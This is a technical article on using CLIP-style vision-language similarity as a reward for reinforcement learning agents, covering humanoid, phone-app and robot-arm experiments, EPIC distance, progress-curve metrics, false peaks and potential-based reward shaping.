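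The highest-scoring pose was sometimes wrong. With a single camera in front, the best match for holding a blue box had the box well away from the body, because the two looked close together only from that angle. Adding views from the left and right helped. Other top-scoring poses had the humanoid floating with its legs lined up with the horizon, as though the horizon were something to sit or lie on. Such a reward teaches the agent to produce a particular image, which may not show what the designer intended.

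Looking different from the starting pose is also not always enough. Cachet and colleagues gradually moved the humanoid from a pose with its right hand raised to one with its left hand raised, and scored each position against two sentences, one for each raised hand. The two scores rose and fell together, as they did for a video of a real person. The pictures are easy to tell apart, but the vectors of the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.9978. Vectors this close could still give scores up to 0.07 apart for some image, but in these tests the scores stayed nearly the same. An agent told to raise its left hand would get almost the same reward for raising its right. The task with both arms raised avoids this problem.

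The humanoid results count against the idea that a familiar name is enough to make a goal learnable. They don't show whether a familiar name is necessary, because all eight poses have one. Testing this would require poses that look very different from standing but have no common name, such as one knee on the floor with the opposite arm stretched out behind. If agents learned these as easily as kneeling, ease of captioning would matter little, but failure to learn them would support the caption explanation.

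### Household objects and phone apps

Baumli and colleagues tested their yes-or-no reward on quite different goals. Their Playhouse environment is a simulated home that the agent sees in first person. The easiest tasks were to find an object and get as close to it as possible, harder ones were to lift the object, and the hardest were to pick it up and put it down near another. AndroidEnv is an emulated Android phone that the agent operates by swiping, touching and typing. There the agent had to open a given app, either from a list of ten common ones, such as Gmail and Calculator, or from a longer list that added fifty less familiar ones.

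In each environment, a single policy trained on many goals, each given as a sentence. Baumli and colleagues evaluated the agent on goals it had not trained on, and they recorded the true reward from the simulator but never gave it to the agent. As the agent collected more CLIP reward, its true reward rose, although a steady gap remained between the two because the CLIP reward was sometimes wrong about whether the agent had reached the goal. Within the length of training they could run, they saw no reward hacking, where the true reward falls while the CLIP reward keeps rising.

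These tasks required little guidance from the reward, since an agent can sometimes reach such goals by chance. On a phone, an app may be only a tap or a few swipes away. Training on many goals probably helped too, because an agent that has learned to walk up to one object can use the same skill to reach others. The results show that CLIP can recognize these end states well enough to train an agent, but not whether it can recognize progress toward them.

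One of their experiments bears directly on captions. Baumli and colleagues tried four ways of phrasing the phone tasks, with the name of the app in place of [TASK]:

- "Open [TASK]"
- "Open the [TASK] app"
- "Screenshot of [TASK]"
- "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android"

Agents earned more true reward when the sentence described the finished screen than when it read "Open [TASK]", and more specific wording generally helped. Baumli and colleagues, who trained the agents, suggest that this is due to the captions CLIP learned from, in which an action verb like "open" is less useful than a description of the successful state. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment can't confirm it.

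The better templates not only use a different verb from the worse ones but also name the type of picture. Radford and colleagues had already found that adding "a photo of" to a description improves CLIP's ability to match it with the right image. The improvement might therefore come entirely from the word "screenshot" rather than from describing an end state. Testing a template such as "Screenshot of a phone opening Gmail" would help to separate these explanations, because it names the type of picture but describes an action.

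The softmax in this reward makes the effect of the verb harder to explain. The reward depends only on how much better the image matches the target app's sentence than the sentences for other apps, so if they all start with "Open" and the verb lowers every similarity equally, the reward doesn't change. To do harm, the verb has to make the apps harder to tell apart, for instance by taking up part of the text vector that would otherwise reflect the app's name. Any uninformative word could do that, whether or not it describes an action.

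### Realistic colors and larger models

Rocamonde and colleagues didn't use the humanoid as it came. They gave the body and the background more realistic colors, and they replaced the camera that follows the humanoid with a fixed one pointing slightly downward. For kneeling, they checked how much these changes mattered, and they also tried smaller CLIP models:

| Colors | Camera | CLIP model | Success at kneeling |
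|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | ViT-bigG-14 | 36% |
| Realistic | Original | ViT-bigG-14 | 91% |
| Realistic | Moved | ViT-bigG-14 | 100% |
| Realistic | Moved | ViT-H-14 | 0% |
| Realistic | Moved | ViT-L-14 | 0% |
| Realistic | Moved | RN50 | 0% |

Recoloring the scene raised success from 36% to 91% with the same sentence and the same model. Domain shift predicts this effect, unlike the caption explanation. In the same paper, agents learned to drive a toy car up a hill only after the hill and the car got realistic textures, which also supports domain shift. Moving the camera seems to matter less, although nobody tested the new camera with the old colors. Realistic colors weren't always enough, since agents still failed to cross their arms with them.

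The effect of model size is even larger. RN50 is one of the original CLIP models. The other three come from OpenCLIP, and Rocamonde and colleagues describe them as trained on the same web collection, LAION-5B. If so, all three learned from the same captions about kneeling, yet only the largest could teach it. Caption content therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether a goal is learnable. It may still be a cause, because a larger model may get more out of the few captions that describe a pose exactly.

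Each model size had only two seeds, and kneeling was the only task. Lindner and colleagues say human evaluation was too expensive to repeat for other poses, though they expect similar results. They also mention that in early trials with smaller CLIP models, some agents seemed to hack the reward, and that this disappeared with larger models. That would mean the smaller models gave high scores to the wrong poses, which is worse for an agent than a score that gives it no direction.

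Baumli and colleagues found a more gradual improvement. They tested how well models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters detected success in a fixed set of recorded Playhouse episodes. For each model they varied the threshold for giving a reward, which trades missed successes against false positives. With larger models, reducing one kind of error increased the other by less, and agents trained on these models' rewards earned more true reward on goals they had not trained on. In the spatial and temporal tests of Kamath and colleagues, however, scale did not help. Size seems to help models recognize that a robot is kneeling or holding an object, but it may not help them judge how close the robot is to doing so.

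### What EPIC distance leaves out

Measuring success rates requires someone to watch the trained agents, so Rocamonde and colleagues also used EPIC distance, which needs no trained agents. EPIC distance (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*) treats two rewards as equal if they always make the same policies optimal, even when their values differ.

The calculation starts by removing a certain kind of extra payment from both rewards, namely the discounted change in some score of states. Over a long episode such payments add up to an amount that depends only on where the agent started, so they never change which policy is best. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between what is left of the two rewards over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

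$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 when they rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, a sparse reward on a small grid and a dense version of it have a distance of 0. This is intentional, since both lead to the same best behavior. An agent may learn much faster from the dense one, but the distance does not measure that.

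For the humanoid, a person's yes-or-no labels served as the perfect goal detector. Rocamonde and colleagues show that the correlation then reduces to

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{goal}} - m_{\text{other}}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where the two *m*'s are the average CLIP rewards in goal states and in all other states, σ is the standard deviation of the CLIP reward over the whole sample, and *p* is the share of goal states. Suppose that a reward is 0.30 in every goal state and 0.20 everywhere else. The averages differ by 0.10, and σ is 0.10 times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), so the correlation is exactly 1 and the distance is 0. This is a perfect result for a reward that tells the agent nothing until it has arrived.

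A more helpful reward can have a larger EPIC distance from the yes-or-no goal label. Take three equally common states, the start, a halfway state and the goal, with rewards of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Their correlation with the labels 0, 0 and 1 is about 0.87, which gives a distance of about 0.26. This penalty is reasonable because an agent could collect 0.25 per step by staying halfway, where the label would give it nothing. But the rise from 0.20 to 0.25 could also lead an inexperienced agent toward the goal.

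Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The guarantee assumes that the agent has found that policy, and that the sample used to measure the distance covers the transitions that the best policies lead to. Gleave and colleagues show why coverage matters with a maze and a reward called Mirage. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward is 0.017 when measured on transitions from random movement, but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert movement. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

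The labeled humanoid images all came from the training run in which the largest CLIP model gave its highest reward, so they should include poses that this model scores highly. They may miss poses that only a smaller model overrates, which are the poses an agent trained on that smaller model would end up in.

On these images, EPIC distance improved smoothly as the CLIP models got larger, while success at kneeling stayed at 0% for three models and then jumped to 100%. Rocamonde and colleagues note that it is hard to predict from the distance how large the CLIP model must be before an agent starts to learn. One reason could be that the sample lacks some poses. Another could be that the smaller models' scores don't guide the agent from standing to kneeling, which a comparison with yes-or-no labels cannot detect.

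## What does the score do between the start and the goal?

An agent that starts far from the goal can follow a score only if the score changes along the way, and EPIC distance doesn't measure whether it does. A more direct test is to score the frames of a successful attempt and plot the scores in order. If CLIP-style rewards favor end states, the scores should correlate only weakly with progress until the finished scene appears.

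Such curves have roughly four shapes. A rising curve goes up as the task advances, so an agent can follow it. A flat curve barely changes before the goal, so it gives the agent no direction. A noisy curve moves up and down for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shadow or the angle of the arm. A misleading curve falls while the robot makes progress, perhaps because the gripper hides the handle from the camera, so it rewards the agent for backing away. Real curves often mix these shapes, and any of the four shapes can peak at the goal.

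### Putting a number on the shape

Researchers usually reduce a curve to a single number, most often a rank correlation between score and time. Spearman's version ranks the *n* frames of an attempt once by score and once by time. If no two scores are equal, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of frame *i*. The result is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before, around 0 if the order is random, and −1 if the score always falls. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, apply it to expert demonstrations and call it value-order correlation. Kendall's version looks at all pairs of frames and subtracts the share in the wrong order from the share in the right order. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. A simpler measure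 is the share of steps on which the score rises.

The scores below are invented, for five evenly spaced frames of a robot opening a drawer:

| Shape | Scores | Spearman | Pearson | Steps that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Flat, then a jump | 0.200, 0.201, 0.202, 0.203, 0.290 | 1 | 0.73 | 4 of 4 |
| Noisy | 0.20, 0.25, 0.22, 0.27, 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 2 of 4 |
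| Misleading, then a jump | 0.24, 0.23, 0.22, 0.21, 0.29 | 0 | 0.41 | 1 of 4 |

Rank correlation ignores the size of the changes, so the flat curve gets a perfect 1. If its first four scores fell from 0.203 to 0.200, the rank correlation would drop to 0, although the difference would hardly affect an agent. Pearson correlation takes size into account, but the jump at the end dominates, so the misleading curve gets 0.41 even though it falls on three of its four steps. Counting the rising steps identifies the misleading curve but not the flat one, unless a rise has to exceed some minimum to count.

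A low rank correlation also doesn't show that a score fails to recognize the goal. If an attempt has *n* = 30 frames, the last frame always gets the highest score, and the other 29 are ranked at random, the expected Spearman correlation is 3/(*n* + 1), or about 0.10. A perfect goal detector with a little random variation everywhere else would therefore have almost the same correlation as a score that is random throughout.

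Time only approximates progress, since a demonstrator may pause or repeat a movement. Ma and colleagues point out that in tasks like wiping or stirring, the frames have no single correct order. They also found that generative VLMs given frames in order tend to output steadily rising numbers, even for failed attempts. CLIP can't use the order this way because it scores each frame separately. *ViVa* (2026), which compares models that estimate task progress, warns that a higher correlation doesn't always mean a better model. One reason is that a flawless demonstration can't show whether the score would drop after a mistake.

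### A pole and a toy car

Before moving on to the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues plotted CLIP's scores for two simple tasks against the position of an object, not against time. In CartPole, the score is highest when the pole is upright and is well shaped around that point, and regularization makes little difference. Agents trained on this score succeeded in every test for most regularization strengths.

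CartPole is an easy test for a score, however. In the standard version, the pole starts nearly upright, so the agent only has to stay close to the goal rather than reach it from a distant state.

The toy car in MountainCar does have to travel, and the shape of the score curve depended on how the scene looked. When the scene was a simple line drawing, the score peaked at roughly the right place but was poorly shaped elsewhere, and training failed. A preference for end states would produce a similar pattern. But once Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures and goal-baseline regularization, the score was well shaped along the whole hill. With strong regularization, it even resembled the slope of the hill. Agents then succeeded in every test at most regularization strengths, as in CartPole.

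As with the recolored humanoid, the effect of the textures points to domain shift rather than missing captions. Regularization only removes parts of CLIP's vector for the picture, so the vector apparently already contained information about the car's position, but other features of the picture obscured it in the plain cosine similarity.

The car also shows why a useful score doesn't have to rise steadily over time. In the standard exercise, the car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up the hill, so it has to roll back and forth to gather speed. A score shaped like the hill therefore rises and falls with every swing, even in a successful attempt. Its rank correlation with time could be mediocre, yet agents learned the task from a score of this shape.

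### A button and six short episodes

Robot arms are a harder test because the relevant changes take up less of the picture. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored the frames of an expert policy pressing a button in Meta-World. They plotted the score next to the distance between the gripper and the goal, an independent measure of progress. The score tracked progress in some parts of the attempt but not in others. Fu and colleagues call such rewards fuzzy because the rewards capture the rough meaning of a scene but get details wrong, and they attribute the errors to domain shift. Policies they trained on the score made similar errors.

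This is a single attempt, and the score comes from *LIV* (2023), a model adapted for robotics that has the same architecture as CLIP but was trained further on first-person kitchen videos. That training was meant to make its scores track progress, so LIV should have an advantage over plain CLIP here. But the sentence was "press a button from the top", which describes an action rather than a finished scene. Baumli and colleagues found that such wording worked worse for phone apps, so it may explain part of the mismatch.

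In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) used goal sentences that describe the end state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". They took six successful episodes from five simulated tasks and picked four frames from each, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion, which gives 18 forward transitions. A small CLIP model's score rose by more than 0.001 on 13 of them. For comparison, they had a generative VLM describe each frame in words and measured how similar the description was to the goal sentence. The best version of this method got 12 of 18. Its captions sometimes described progress that hadn't happened, such as a peg being "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table.

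This sample is too small to prove much. If each transition were a coin toss, a score would rise on 13 or more of them about 5% of the time, and on 12 or more about 12% of the time. The score rose at every step in only two of the six episodes.

The score that Zhang and colleagues tested isn't plain CLIP similarity either, since it includes a penalty for looking like the first frame:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{sentence}) - 0.3\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{first image})$$

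The first frame has a similarity of 1 to itself, so any visible change reduces the penalty and raises the score. Six of the 18 transitions start from the first frame. If the penalty was enough to make all six positive, then the score rose on only 7 of the remaining 12, and 12 coin tosses would give at least 7 heads 39% of the time. The smaller penalty also contributes to the clear rise in all six episodes when the first frame is compared directly with the last. The comparison includes no results for the goal sentence alone, so it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from CLIP matching the frames to the goal.

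The differences between tasks are more informative than the total. Zhang and colleagues report that the score rose reliably as a drawer opened and as a four-legged robot walked to its target, two tasks whose goal looks very different from the start. (These tasks make up three of the six episodes, which doesn't quite match their count of two episodes in which the score rose throughout.) The score changed less, and more noisily, during peg insertion and cube stacking. The peg is about 7 pixels long in the image CLIP receives, and this CLIP model divides the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The whole peg can fit inside one square, so the model may lack the visual detail to follow the insertion, whatever captions it was trained on.

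For the drawer, by contrast, the score distinguished a partly open state from both a shut and a fully open one, even though captions are thought to rarely mention such intermediate states. But the penalty alone could produce this curve, since the drawer looks less and less like the first frame as it opens.

### Five tasks from Meta-World

*VLP* (2025), a paper on learning from preferences, reports how strongly several scores, including plain CLIP similarity, correlate with Meta-World's hand-written rewards. This avoids using time as a stand-in for progress. The comparison also covers LIV and two models trained on videos for robotics, VIP and R3M. The α = 1 column shows CLIP with full goal-baseline regularization.

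| Task | CLIP | CLIP, α = 1 | LIV | VIP | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 0.13 | −0.08 | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Closing a door | −0.31 | −0.49 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Closing a drawer | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Closing a faucet | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Opening a window | 0.34 | −0.33 | −0.57 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Average | −0.06 | −0.17 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

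CLIP's average correlation with the true reward is close to zero because the correlation is positive on some tasks and negative on others. CLIP's score tends to rise with the true reward for the window, but it tends to fall as the true reward rises for the door and the faucet. A closed door is familiar and has a common name, so the caption explanation would lead us to expect a high score at the end and probably a positive correlation. The regularization that fixed the problem with the toy car made the correlation worse on three of these tasks and better on two.

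The figures are not very precise. VLM-RM at α = 0 is by definition a plain CLIP similarity, yet its correlation for the door is −0.15 instead of −0.31. *VLP* also suggests that the hand-written rewards for the button, the drawer and the window may not represent the goal accurately.

The correlations also fail to predict how well agents learn. In the same paper, agents trained on R3M's score had the lowest average success rate, 38.5%, even though R3M has the highest average correlation in the table. Agents trained on CLIP's score reached 51.7%, and for the drawer they reached 69.4% despite the negative correlation. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully. They regard CLIP-style similarity as a rough semantic guide that has to be adjusted before it can measure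 progress.

RoboCLIP gives one score for a whole video, so tracing its score over time requires feeding it partial videos. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) compared its own reward model with a version of RoboCLIP fine-tuned on Meta-World tasks. On inspection, RoboCLIP's rewards rose less smoothly over successful episodes and separated successes from failures less clearly.

### Sentences and goal pictures

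The goal can also be an image of the finished scene, and the score is then the similarity between that image and the current frame. If a model's score curves are poor with a sentence but good with an image, its image encoder must be capturing changes that similarity to the sentence doesn't reflect.

*SPOC* (2025) allows this comparison on real videos of food that changes gradually as someone chops, peels or grates it. The videos come from YouTube and first-person recordings. The results below are Kendall correlations with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

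| Score | YouTube videos | First-person videos |
|---|---|---|
| LIV with a sentence | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| LIV with a goal picture | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| VIP with a goal picture | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Share of the food already changed, as marked by people | 0.67 | 0.65 |

When the goal was given as a sentence, LIV's correlation on the YouTube videos was 0.03, which means it put about 52% of the frame pairs in the right order. It got about 73% right with a goal picture. The human markings reached only about 84%, so the curves from goal pictures are usable, if imperfect. Fine-tuning LIV didn't help with sentences, and its correlation on these videos fell to −0.05.

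Domain shift is a weak explanation for this failure, because LIV had trained on kitchen videos and the test used real cooking. The result fits better with the idea that scores based on sentences don't distinguish a half-chopped onion from a chopped one. But part of the advantage of goal pictures may have nothing to do with the task. Frames close together in time share lighting, camera position and clutter, so similarity to the last frame can rise even if the model can't recognize chopping.

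Ma and colleagues found a similar gap in robot recordings. They took 20 attempts from each of 50 collections and used the last frame as the goal wherever there was no written instruction. When the goal was a sentence, LIV's order of the frames looked random. The order was much better when the goal was a picture, which they attribute partly to the problem being easier, since image similarity alone can produce a rising curve. The two kinds of goal came from different collections, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in *SPOC*.

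### Does the score at least peak at the end?

Most of these measurements can't distinguish a score that recognizes only the goal from one that recognizes nothing. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 15 simulated and 20 real tasks for two-armed robots. LIV, the only scorer in the comparison based on image-text similarity, had an average Spearman correlation with time of 0.08. A score that ranks the frames randomly and then peaks during the last 3% of the episode would get about the same correlation, so this number alone would be compatible with a strong preference for end states.

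Their test of success recognition suggests otherwise. It averages the score over the last 2% of each episode and checks how often a successful episode ends with a higher score than an unsuccessful one. LIV ranked 54% of the pairs correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while the best model reached 90%. The test is strict because a robot may make one mistake and still complete the rest of the task, so a failed episode can end with a scene that looks almost finished. LIV may still score a finished scene higher than an untouched one, but it can't reliably tell a finished scene from a nearly finished one, which a reward needs to do even if it only has to detect the goal.

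Liu and colleagues also measured how steadily each score moves. They divide the net change over an episode by the sum of all its ups and downs, then multiply by the share of time in which the score changes at all. A steadily rising curve gets 1. LIV got 0.03, and the best model without demonstrations of the tasks got only 0.25. LIV's low value means that its ups and downs added up to many times its net change. The measure doesn't depend on the size of the movements, so a curve with large swings can get the same value as a nearly flat one with small fluctuations.

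Another of their tests plays a successful episode forward and then backward, to see whether the score falls as the robot's work is undone. LIV got 0.08, the same as in the forward test. A model that scores each frame separately will always get the same result in both tests, because every frame keeps its score when the order is reversed. LIV did even worse, at 0.02, on long tasks in which the robot returns to similar-looking positions. A single picture may not show whether the robot is about to repeat a step or has already done so.

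## How does a flat or uneven score affect learning?

Measured score curves rarely rise steadily from start to goal. How much this harms an agent depends on the shape of the curve, the discount factor, the length of the path to the goal, and what happens when the agent gets there. The examples below use invented scores because these effects are easier to see in small constructed cases than in trained agents.

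### Flat stretches and repeated errors

Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. If the score changes only at the goal, the agent has no better method than guessing until its first success. If the score also rose after the fifth choice, the agent could learn the first half in about 32 attempts and the second half in about 32 more. If it rose after every correct choice, about 20 attempts would be enough.

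*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about the agent's network parameters. If almost no small change to the parameters affects the return, training resembles a random walk, and the time it takes grows with the square of the distance it must cover. A distance of 10 takes about 100 steps, but two stretches of 5 take about 25 each, or 50 in total. Rewards at evenly spaced subgoals could therefore speed up learning by a factor equal to the number of stretches. This best case assumes that the subgoals lie on a fairly direct route through parameter space.

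Random errors in a score are less harmful than repeated ones because they average out. Suppose a pose should score 0.26 and each visit adds a new random error of about 0.04. After 100 visits, the average is typically off by only 0.004. But CLIP gives the same picture the same score every time. If it scores this pose at 0.30 because the pose resembles the goal from the camera's angle, the agent receives 0.30 on all 100 visits, and more visits won't correct the error. Domain shift and missing captions would both cause repeated errors like this.

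Training also steers the agent toward errors that raise the score. If 10,000 poses were all equally far from the goal, and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest-scoring pose would be overrated by nearly 0.04. Similar poses have similar errors, so fewer of the errors are independent in practice, but an agent that maximizes the score will still tend toward the overrated poses.

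### Staying at a false peak

A false peak is a state that scores higher than the states around it but is not the goal. Suppose an agent is in a pose that looks nearly finished and scores 0.30 at every step. The goal scores 0.31, and every step on the way there scores 0.26. The discount factor is 0.99, and the episode has no time limit.

If the agent stays where it is, its return is 0.30/(1 − 0.99) = 30. If it leaves, spends *n* steps on the path and then remains at the goal, its return is

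$$G = 0.26\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + 0.31\,\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = 26 + 5\cdot 0.99^n$$

Leaving gives a higher return than staying only if 0.99ⁿ is greater than 0.8, which means a path of 22 steps or fewer. The return from leaving is 30.01 at 22 steps and 29.97 at 23. On a longer path, staying is the best policy for this reward, so even a perfect learner that knows every score in advance would stay, and more training or better exploration would not help.

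The general condition is

$$\gamma^n > \frac{\text{peak}-\text{path}}{\text{goal}-\text{path}}$$

so the result depends on the differences between the scores and not on their level. If the goal scored 0.35, leaving would pay on paths of up to 80 steps. A lower discount factor makes the trap worse. With the 0.95 that Rocamonde and colleagues used for their humanoid, the original scores would keep the agent at the false peak whenever the path takes more than 4 steps. A time limit has a similar effect because it leaves less time at the goal. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps remaining, the longest worthwhile path shrinks from 22 steps to 13.

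An agent that is still learning may fail on much shorter paths. It learns that the goal scores 0.31 only after reaching it, and its first step away from the false peak lowers its score by 0.04.

### Waiting instead of finishing

A designer who can detect success might give the agent a reward of 1 for it and add the similarity only as guidance, with a small weight. Even if the similarity has no false peak, the combined reward can favor waiting near the goal over reaching it. Suppose success ends the episode, the similarity is 0.25 just before the goal, and its weight is 0.05. The agent then gets 0.0125 for every step it waits there. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, waiting forever has a discounted return of 0.0125/0.01 = 1.25, more than the single success reward of 1.

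The agent would prefer to wait even if the goal were one step away. Waiting *k* steps and then finishing yields 1.25 − 0.25 · 0.99ᵏ, which increases with *k*. Under a time limit, the best plan is to wait until the last moment and then finish.

Reducing the weight below 0.04 removes the incentive in this example, but it also weakens the guidance. At a weight of 0.04, a 0.01 rise in similarity adds only 0.0004 to the reward. RoboCLIP gives a single reward at the last step, so its reward can't accumulate in this way.

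### Paying for the change in score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without changing which policies are best. Reward shaping means adding rewards to the task reward to guide learning. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns every state a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in that score when it moves from *s* to *s*′:

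$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent trains on the task reward plus *F*. To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted shaping payments over an episode of *T* steps:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big]$$

The first bracket contributes γΦ(*s*₁), and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, so the sum telescopes to

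$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first term is zero. If it never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as *T* grows, provided the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. In both cases the new return is the original return minus Φ(*s*₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so this subtraction is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking.

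The same calculation works from any state in the middle of an episode. The value of each available action falls by Φ(*s*), as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) writes it:

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Here *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

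In the waiting example, the potential before the goal would be 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and the potential at the goal would be zero because the episode ends there. Each step of waiting now earns a reward of 0.99 × 0.0125 − 0.0125 = −0.000125, for a discounted total of −0.0125 over an infinite wait. Finishing at once gives a return of 1 − 0.0125 = 0.9875. The advantage of finishing at once over waiting forever is therefore 1, the same as without the similarity. Waiting *k* steps before finishing lowers the return to 0.99ᵏ − 0.0125.

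Potential-based shaping also doesn't reward going in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received extra reward for progress, and rode in circles to collect it repeatedly. With potential-based shaping, a loop that returns to its starting state *s* after *k* steps earns a total discounted shaping reward of (γᵏ − 1)Φ(*s*), which is never positive if the potential Φ is at least zero.

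Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing about the task's rewards and dynamics, potential-based shaping is the only kind that is certain to preserve the best policies. A different bonus may be harmless in one task, but it will be harmful in some others.

### The conditions

Most practical episodes stop after a fixed number of steps *H*, wherever the agent is. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the term γᴴΦ(*s*ᴴ) then stays in the return and depends on the agent's actions. If γ = 0.99 and a false peak has a potential of 2, an agent that is there when the episode ends after 50 steps keeps 0.99⁵⁰ × 2 ≈ 1.21, more than a success reward of 1. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at the last step, which cancels the shaping reward accumulated so far.

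*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when a task rewards only success, setting the shaping potential to zero at the end of every episode leaves all failed episodes with the same return, as if there were no shaping. An agent that half-opens a drawer scores no better than one that never moves. Individual steps still reward progress, but the final step cancels those rewards. A learning algorithm that estimates the value of each state can use the step rewards, but one that compares only whole episodes can't. The paper's method therefore leaves the terminal potentials unchanged and gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

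Shaping also needs a task reward, and VLM-RM has none because the similarity is its only reward. If a designer turned that similarity into a potential and added nothing else, every policy would have a return of −Φ(*s*₀), so the agent would have no reason to prefer the goal. Potential-based shaping can make a CLIP score safer to use as guidance, but the designer still has to supply a reliable signal of success.

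### What a good potential has to do

Bahrpeyma separates two questions: whether the best policy for the shaped task is also best for the original task, and whether the shaped task is easier to learn. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but there is much less theory on whether shaping makes learning easier.

A flat potential doesn't make the task easier. If Φ has the same value *c* everywhere before the goal, each step before the goal adds −(1 − γ)*c* to the reward whatever the agent does, so the agent still has to find the goal by chance.

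An uneven potential can slow the agent down. In the false peak example, with the scores as potentials and a success reward at the goal, staying at the peak now gives a reward of −0.003 per step, and the first step onto the path gives −0.0426. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay. In the long run the two choices are equal even if the agent never finds the goal, because both total −0.30. The path's penalty is larger at first but only 0.0026 per step afterwards. The agent has to learn this from experience, however, and until then the false peak continues to attract it.

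Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as giving the agent the potential as its initial estimate of the values. A potential close to the true values therefore saves time, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one. Even a sensible potential may not save much time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested shaping on a humanoid robot, which learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping rewards, though the potential-based form was much less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

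### A potential learned from comparisons

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested a potential learned from a generative VLM's comparisons instead of CLIP similarity. They showed the VLM two camera images and a sentence such as "Open a drawer", and asked which image was closer to the goal or whether there was no difference. They then trained a smaller network to give the preferred image of each pair a higher score, using a softmax over the two scores to predict the VLM's choice.

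The potential is 0.9 times the sigmoid of the network's score, except in terminal states, where it is zero. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the success reward of 1. If success ends the episode, the total reward for the last step is therefore at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the potential just before the goal were 2, that reward would be −1. The best policy would be the same in theory, but an inexperienced agent would be penalized for its first success.

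The potential changes during training, because the program collects 20 new comparisons every 4,000 steps and trains the network further. Müller and Kudenko cite a proof that the guarantee also holds when the potential changes over time, and recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience after each update. Bahrpeyma cautions that there is little theory on how changing rewards interact with stored experience and learned value estimates. The guarantee covers the best policies, which an actual training run may not find.

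The experiments covered seven simulated robot tasks, with five training runs for each task and method. Four tasks came from Meta-World and three from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with many distracting objects. Müller and Kudenko measured how often the VLMs were right by having them compare 100 images per task in every combination and order. Always choosing the second image would be correct 49.5% of the time.

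| Task | Correct comparisons | Learning with shaping, compared with the success reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 59.4% | Faster, and faster than with the hand-written dense reward |
| Opening a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Opening a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |
| Opening a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Opening a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turning on a burner | 70.2% | Faster |
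| Flipping a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |

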